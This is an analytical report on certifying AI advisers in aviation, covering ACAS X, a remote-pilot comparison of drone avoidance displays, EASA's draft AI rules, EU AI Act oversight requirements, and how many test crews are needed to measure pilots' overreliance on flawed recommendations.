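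In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, training improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Another remedy is to automate the response. Airbus offers a function that flies the manoeuvre through the autopilot or guides the pilot through it. In the simulator, an automatic response increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

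### ACAS X: advice looked up in a table

The FAA has funded ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, since 2008. ACAS X uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates before the system is installed, instead of hand-written rules. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xu is for drones.

The calculation starts with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move from one second to the next. Designers set penalties for a collision and, much smaller, for an unnecessary alert or a change of instruction. The computer then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet, using a method called dynamic programming. In simplified form, the value of action *a* in situation *s* is:

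Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here, r is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the value of the best action available in s′. In flight, the current situation is uncertain, so the system weights the values in the table by the probability of each situation and picks the action with the highest average.

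As an invented example, suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points. A climb carries a penalty of 20 points if it was unnecessary and 50 if the aircraft were on a collision course, because the climb might not prevent the collision. If the chance of a collision course is 5%, the expected penalty is 50 for doing nothing and 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 50 = 21.5 for climbing, so the system advises a climb. If the chance is 1%, the expected penalty is 10 for doing nothing and 20.3 for climbing, so the system gives no advice.

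The pilot hears only "climb, climb", much as with TCAS. No pilot could inspect the table in flight, and its numbers would not explain the advice. Experts therefore evaluated the system mainly by its behaviour. They simulated many encounters, counted near-collisions and alerts, and adjusted the design. EUROCONTROL lists measures meant to keep the advice acceptable to pilots, such as limiting how often the system reverses its advice or tells a pilot to cross the other aircraft's altitude.

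These simulations also need a model of the pilot. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations in which differences in pilots' responses mattered more than the difference between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A safety estimate that assumes pilots always follow the advice exactly could therefore be badly wrong, even if the table is excellent.

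In early tests of ACAS Xu, remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to the system's earlier, less urgent guidance, including the time to coordinate with a controller. Several pilots lost the required separation because they chose a poor manoeuvre, spent too long talking to the controller or returned to their route too soon.

### Nine remote pilots compare bands with a route

That earlier guidance leaves the pilot more to decide than the instruction "climb" does. ACAS Xu marks the headings to avoid as yellow bands around a compass, and the pilot chooses among the remaining headings. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR has developed an alternative that uses both aircraft's planned routes to propose a complete path around the conflict.

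Stroeve and colleagues showed nine professional remote pilots videos of both systems handling two encounters between drones. The pilots had 30 to 2,000 hours of drone experience and did not know who had developed either system.

| Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Higher for the route | 0.011 |
| Trust | Higher for the route | 0.033 |
| Perceived risk | Lower for the route | 0.049 |
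| Identifying the aircraft's tracks | 81% correct with the route, 78% with bands | Not significant |
| Preference | 8 preferred the route, 1 had no preference | Not reported |

The strongest result is for competence. Every pilot who scored the two systems differently on competence scored the route higher, and only this rating's difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for three tests. Pilots mostly found it clear how both kinds of guidance were produced. They had more trouble seeing how the bands would get them safely past the other aircraft, because the bands kept changing and showed no overall plan.

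However, the comparison favoured the route. The participants could not fly the drones themselves, so their ratings of ACAS Xu partly reflected the poor choices of a simulated pilot. In the ACAS Xu videos, this simulated pilot always turned to the nearest safe heading, then back towards the original course when the bands allowed. In one encounter, this left the drone zigzagging until it flew parallel to the other aircraft without getting past. Several participants said they would have turned behind the other aircraft early on, which the bands permitted.

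The proposed route worked in every video, so higher trust was reasonable, but this doesn't show that the trust was well calibrated. A test in which the other drone left its planned route would be more revealing, because the proposed route depends on that plan. The helicopter pilots in the Delft experiment also gave their highest ratings to a display that proposed a route, although it led most of them to miss a shorter one.

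Stroeve and colleagues argue that a single proposed solution is easier to validate because a pilot's response to it is more predictable than a choice among headings. They are probably right, but they underestimate the remaining uncertainty. Most pilots over Europe did not fully follow even advice as specific as "climb".

### When a rule can replace judgement

Engineers and regulators decide in advance that advice from TCAS and ACAS Xa deserves trust, and pilots are trained and required to follow it. Pilots are hardly expected to tell good advice from bad themselves.

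Whether a rule to comply is better than letting pilots use their judgement depends on how often the advice is wrong and how well pilots spot the errors. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 times, and pilots using their judgement reject half of the wrong advice but also 5% of the right advice. Over 1,000 recommendations, they reject an average of 0.5 wrong ones and about 50 right ones. A rule to comply is then better unless following wrong advice is at least 100 times as harmful as refusing right advice. If the system is wrong once in ten times, the same pilots reject 50 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones, so judgement is better if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

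Collision avoidance suits a rule for other reasons too. The task is narrow enough to simulate many times, and success is easy to define. The system usually has better information than the pilot about the other aircraft's path, and an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet normally does little harm. The few exceptions to the rule mostly cover dangers that pilots train to recognise, such as terrain.

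A diversion adviser has few of these advantages. Experts may disagree about the best airport, and the crew often have information that the software lacks. They also usually have minutes rather than seconds to decide. If pilots had been required to comply, everyone who received the flawed Hanover recommendation would have followed it. Such a requirement would be even less suitable for a language model that answers any question a crew might ask, because nobody can list the situations to test.

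Future cockpits may contain both kinds of advice, which would make training harder. Pilots would have to obey "climb" at once but question a recommended airport before accepting it, without carrying either habit over to the other kind of advice.

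## What regulators ask to see before approval

A rule requiring pilots to comply would not suit a diversion adviser, so a regulator approving one needs evidence about the crew as well as the software. In November 2025, EASA proposed what that evidence should cover in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft covers explanations, human factors and oversight, but it appears to let applicants decide how many pilots to test and how many mistakes they may make.

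### Assistants and teammates

EASA presents the NPA as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications are general, and a second proposal is meant to fit them into the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and then adjusts the evidence it expects according to their effect on safety.

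In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) defines Level 1 as AI that helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. At Level 2, the AI also makes decisions or acts automatically, under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention, and the NPA does not cover them. The examples below come from AIN (2024) and 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules.

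| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | AI-enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Hears a controller's radio call and suggests the new frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically as directed | Adjusts the autopilot under supervision |
| 2B | Works on problems together with a person | Proxima, a virtual co-pilot |

A system that recommends a diversion airport and waits for the crew's answer is Level 1B. If it also reprogrammed the route unless the crew objected, it would be Level 2. The level depends on the authority that designers give the system, so the level and the evidence required would stay the same even if crews stopped checking the advice.

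Level 2 is controversial among pilots. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warned against any rule that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

### Where the draft stands

The consultation ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to EASA's public list, which does not give the number of comments. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued its second proposal, which it had planned for 2026.

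EASA held its annual AI conference in Cologne that month. Its rulemaking manager for AI was due to give an update on the NPA, and other sessions covered large language models, reinforcement learning and advanced automation. The NPA leaves out much of this technology. According to 120magl, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning but excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact. A slide in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives large language models as an example of hybrid AI. The NPA might therefore not cover a chatbot that advises on engine failures, or a controller's assistant trained by reinforcement learning.

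EASA has begun to address some of these systems in guidance. Its latest concept paper adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI, and the agency accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Developers don't have to wait for the final rules. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes that certification projects were already using the agency's earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that existing rules don't adequately cover. For now, a developer would probably have to agree with EASA case by case on what evidence to provide.

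### Getting a diversion adviser into scope

A hypothetical adviser for a two-pilot airliner uses a neural network trained on past diversions to recommend one airport, and shows the weather, runway and fuel figures behind the choice. The crew can accept the recommendation or pick another airport.

According to 120magl, the NPA's provision on scope, DS.AI.010, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An AI recommendation to land on a closed runway could kill people, but only if the crew followed it. To show that the system is eligible, the developer would therefore have to argue that crews would usually notice such an error in time. This is a claim about overreliance, and the developer would have to make it before anyone had looked at the system's explanations.

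The same provision excludes systems that keep learning in service. EASA told Halldale that it expects developers to retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This should help crews, because what they learn about the adviser's weaknesses stays true until the next update. But an update could make their experience misleading, so developers should repeat at least some of the pilot tests after any significant update.

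The adviser also needs a defined operational domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. EASA suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for. For the adviser, the answer might include airports missing from its database and weather reports more than an hour old. The European Cockpit Association worries that AI may stop answering at the edge of its domain, or invent an answer without telling the user. A good test would be to take the adviser outside its domain during a simulated flight, without warning the pilots, and record whether they notice.

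### Explanations a crew can use

According to Mehmeti and colleagues, EASA distinguishes three kinds of explainability: for developers, for the people who govern and maintain the system after deployment, and for end users. The NPA includes the third kind, operational explainability, in DS.AI.170, its provision on human-centred design.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* set the terms for the rulemaking and based it on a 2024 concept paper. The objectives in that paper describe more fully what an explanation has to achieve. The table pairs five of them with tests a developer could run on the imagined adviser.

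| The explanation should | Possible test | Result that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Be clear and unambiguous | Ask pilots what each symbol means | Pilots give different answers |
| Help the pilot judge whether the advice is suitable | Mix sound recommendations with flawed ones | Pilots accept both equally often |
| Have the right amount of detail for the task | Compare short and full versions during a busy approach | Pilots ignore the full version |
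| Come at a useful time | Record when pilots read it | Pilots decide before reading it |
| Be valid | Have engineers compare it with the model's calculation | It gives a reason that had no effect |

The second objective is the closest to calibration, and a questionnaire like Ternus's couldn't show whether the adviser met it.

The last test doesn't require pilots, and they would be poor judges of the result because an explanation can sound sensible to an experienced captain even if the network selected the airport based on other factors.

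An adviser could meet all five objectives and still lead crews to choose an airport like Hanover. EASA's broader idea of transparency includes a system's limitations and assumptions, but a developer might cover these with a page in the manual. A general warning was not enough for most of the pilots who received the Hanover recommendation, so the developer should have to show that pilots remember a limitation when it applies.

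### Errors and overrides

DS.AI.170 also covers shared situation awareness, the division of tasks between people and AI, and error management. The division of tasks matters most at Level 2. Error management is the most important of the three for the imagined adviser, and it has to cover the crew's errors as well as the software's.

EASA used to treat overreliance partly as an ethical issue, alongside matters such as emotional attachment to AI, but Waller's slides show that EASA has moved it to its human factors guidance. The change is sensible because developers can measure overreliance in a simulator, whereas an ethics assessment might have produced only a written assurance.

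In the SafeTEAM project, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) planned such a test for an assistant that helps crews keep a landing approach stable, using simulator exercises with several airline pilots. They defined the performance measures in advance, which stops a developer from collecting many measures and reporting only the flattering ones. A developer testing the diversion adviser could likewise commit in advance to reporting how often crews accepted bad airports and refused good ones.

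EASA recognises that human oversight takes more than placing a person "in the loop", and suggests asking whether that person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Besides a "reject" button, a crew using the imagined adviser would need enough time to find another airport and enough information to know that they should. A useful test would give crews a flawed recommendation while they were handling a failure, then measure how long they took to choose a safe alternative. Some crews should face the same failure without the adviser, because the adviser might slow down a decision they would have made well on their own.

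EASA also wants the amount of evidence to reflect how much people rely on a system. For some software tools that aviation organisations use, it proposes that formal qualification may be unnecessary if someone independently verifies every output. A developer who makes a similar argument for the adviser, on the grounds that captains check its recommendations, should support it with data, because in NASA's experience pilots looked up far fewer weather reports and charts once the planner showed them a probability.

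Monitoring would continue after approval. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Suppose an airline operates 500 flights a day, three in 1,000 divert, and the adviser is wrong on one diversion in 100. The airline would have about 550 diversions a year, but only five or six wrong recommendations. Monitoring could measure how often crews accept advice in general, but it would take years to measure overreliance, meaning how often they accept wrong advice, so it can't replace tests before approval.

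### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act applies to aircraft mostly through EASA's rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to make lawmakers take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write certain rules about AI safety components. Those rules cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, according to EASA's roadmap, which was written when the Act was still a proposal. The NPA is the first step towards meeting this obligation. EASA plans to go further than Article 108 requires, and its list of regulations to amend includes those on aerodromes and on pilot and controller licensing.

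Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The article specifically names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers should be able to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations.

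Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid sometimes failed, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A developer could add a warning to the training course and argue that it had met this part of Article 14, without showing that the warning reduced pilots' mistakes. The article is about what people are able to do, so a regulator also needs to know how they act in practice.

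Most of the Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, as the European Commission explained when it proposed changes to the Act. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Neither new date is in itself a deadline for the imagined adviser, because its obligations would come from aviation rules that EASA has not finished drafting.

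### How an expert review uses EUROCONTROL's requirements

EUROCONTROL's 2025 human factors requirements for human-AI teaming are a more detailed checklist, with 165 items in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. They have no legal force, but developers can use them long before applying for approval. Reviewers can select the requirements that suit a system's maturity and degree of autonomy, so an early mock-up doesn't have to meet those meant for a finished product.

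Human factors specialists, pilots and developers might review the imagined adviser together, asking for evidence on each relevant requirement. For human-centred design, the developers could show that they had interviewed crews about real diversions. For organisational readiness, the group might discover that no airline department was responsible for investigating a pilot's report of bad advice, a problem that a simulator test would probably miss.

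During the review of error management, the developers might point to a colour code that warns of old weather data. The specialists could confirm that the warning exists and is easy to read, but not that a tired crew would act on it. The accurate entry would be "not yet shown", followed by a plan for a simulator test.

A total score would be misleading, because the adviser could meet 160 of the 165 requirements and score 97% even if crews couldn't detect a wrong recommendation. Reviewers should treat some requirements as essential. On the UK's course for controllers, for example, a candidate who is unsatisfactory in safety fails regardless of their other results.

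### The FAA and its SMART system

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for approving AI in much less detail than EASA's draft. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation rules, introduce AI gradually, and use standards developed with industry. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service. It also warns against personifying AI and wants people to treat it as a tool for which humans are responsible, whereas EASA puts more emphasis on humans and AI working as teams.

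The two regulators may still ask for similar evidence. The FAA belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Human factors guidance for AI in the FAA's own systems followed in 2025 and is cited in *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

An American developer of the imagined adviser would also face section 25.1302 of the US regulations, which predates modern AI. It requires equipment installed in the cockpits of large airliners to help crews manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service, as far as practicable. EASA has an equivalent rule. Accepting a bad recommendation is surely such an error, so regulators could ask for evidence on overreliance without any new law. However, the rule covers installed equipment, and an app on a pilot's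 tablet would normally follow a different approval route.

SMART, which proposes changes to traffic plans, is a different case because the FAA both regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. The FAA has published savings for rerouted flights, but there is still little public evidence about how well its managers judge SMART's recommendations.

The FAA could publish a more useful evaluation without revealing how the software works. The evaluation would need to report how many recommendations managers accepted and rejected, what they would have done without SMART, and how often their decisions turned out well. The FAA could also test managers on recorded traffic with some deliberately poor recommendations, without putting flights at risk.

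### A threshold for the machine but not for the crew

EASA's public summaries of the NPA mention no maximum rate of overreliance, no minimum number of participants and no required number of planted failures, and neither does 120magl's more detailed account. Article 14 of the AI Act and section 25.1302 don't set any of these either. Applicants seem to choose these numbers themselves, subject to the regulator's agreement.

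The draft is more specific about hazards. According to 120magl, DS.AI.130 ranks them from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no safety impact. It also ranks their likelihood, defining "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion operating hours. Likelihood and severity together determine how much assurance the AI needs.

For an advisory system, that calculation depends on the crew. Suppose the imagined adviser recommends a dangerous airport once in 10,000 diversions:

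rate of dangerous landings = rate of dangerous advice × overreliance

If crews accept half of the dangerous recommendations, there will be one dangerous landing in 20,000 diversions, compared with one in 200,000 if they accept 5%. A developer who assumes 5% rather than half therefore makes the adviser look ten times safer without changing the software. To support the 5% assumption with 95% confidence, a developer would have to give one dangerous recommendation to each of 59 crews, and every crew would have to reject it. None of the experiments with pilots covered so far was that large.

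Even if the rules set no threshold for overreliance, the safety assessment has to include an assumed value for it. The regulator should at least require the developer to state that value and show where it came from.

### The case for flexibility

A single overreliance threshold doesn't suit every AI adviser, because the consequences of accepting wrong advice differ too much. A crew that accepts a wrong radio frequency will usually discover the mistake on their first call and lose a few seconds, but a crew that accepts a closed runway may not discover it in time. An overreliance rate of 20% might be tolerable for a system that recommends frequencies and far too high for one that recommends runways.

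*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, makes a broader version of this argument. It finds that the Act covers so many techniques and uses that general criteria are inherently hard to derive. It suggests setting general principles for deciding, for example, how accurate a system should be. The argument is weaker for aviation alone, where regulators could set a separate threshold for each kind of advice.

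A good design can also fail a fixed threshold by chance. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that overreliance is below 20%. The smallest test that can show this uses 14 crews, all of whom must reject the planted error. If the true rate of overreliance is only 5%, the chance that all 14 reject it is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so a good adviser would fail about half the time. Allowing one mistake requires 22 crews and raises the chance of passing to about 70%. Larger tests would be fairer, but airline pilots are expensive and hard to recruit.

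Developers might also design for the test. If they knew the planted error was always an old weather report, they could add a large warning about old weather reports and neglect other kinds of error.

### The case for fixed criteria

Aviation regulators already set fixed tests of human performance. To certify a large airliner, a manufacturer must show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, using no more than half of the exits. In the standard test, at least 35% of the passengers must be over 50, which prevents the manufacturer from recruiting only young, fit people. The test does not reproduce the panic or smoke of real evacuations, which vary at least as much as diversions do, but it lets regulators hold every aircraft to the same standard.

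Without such criteria, the developer of the imagined adviser could test it with eight helpful pilots and one obvious error, then report that nobody accepted the error. A competitor might test 60 ordinary crews with subtle errors and find that six accepted them. The competitor's result would look worse even though its test was far better. Flexible rules can therefore reward weak tests unless the regulator has the expertise to recognise them.

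Halldale reports that the group behind the draft also included Boeing, Thales and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. They have knowledge that EASA needs, but they would benefit from being able to choose their own tests. In EASA's (2025) survey of aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, a strong majority wanted robust regulation and oversight, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses.

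For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in a final test. This minimum rules out tests with only a few sympathetic users and can be enough to find design faults, but it is too small to show that an error is rare. If 15 pilots all rejected a bad recommendation, the true rate of overreliance could still be as high as 18%.

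The stronger argument is for standardizing how developers test and report, while letting the acceptable error rate vary with the danger. EASA could require every applicant to plant believable failures chosen by someone independent, and to report overreliance and underreliance separately, with margins of error. It could put default numbers of crews in its acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding, so a developer with good reason could propose another method. For the imagined adviser, the default might be 59 crews if the safety assessment assumes that no more than one crew in 20 would accept a dangerous airport. A developer who could recruit only 14 crews would have to assume that about one in five would accept it, and make the software safe enough to compensate.
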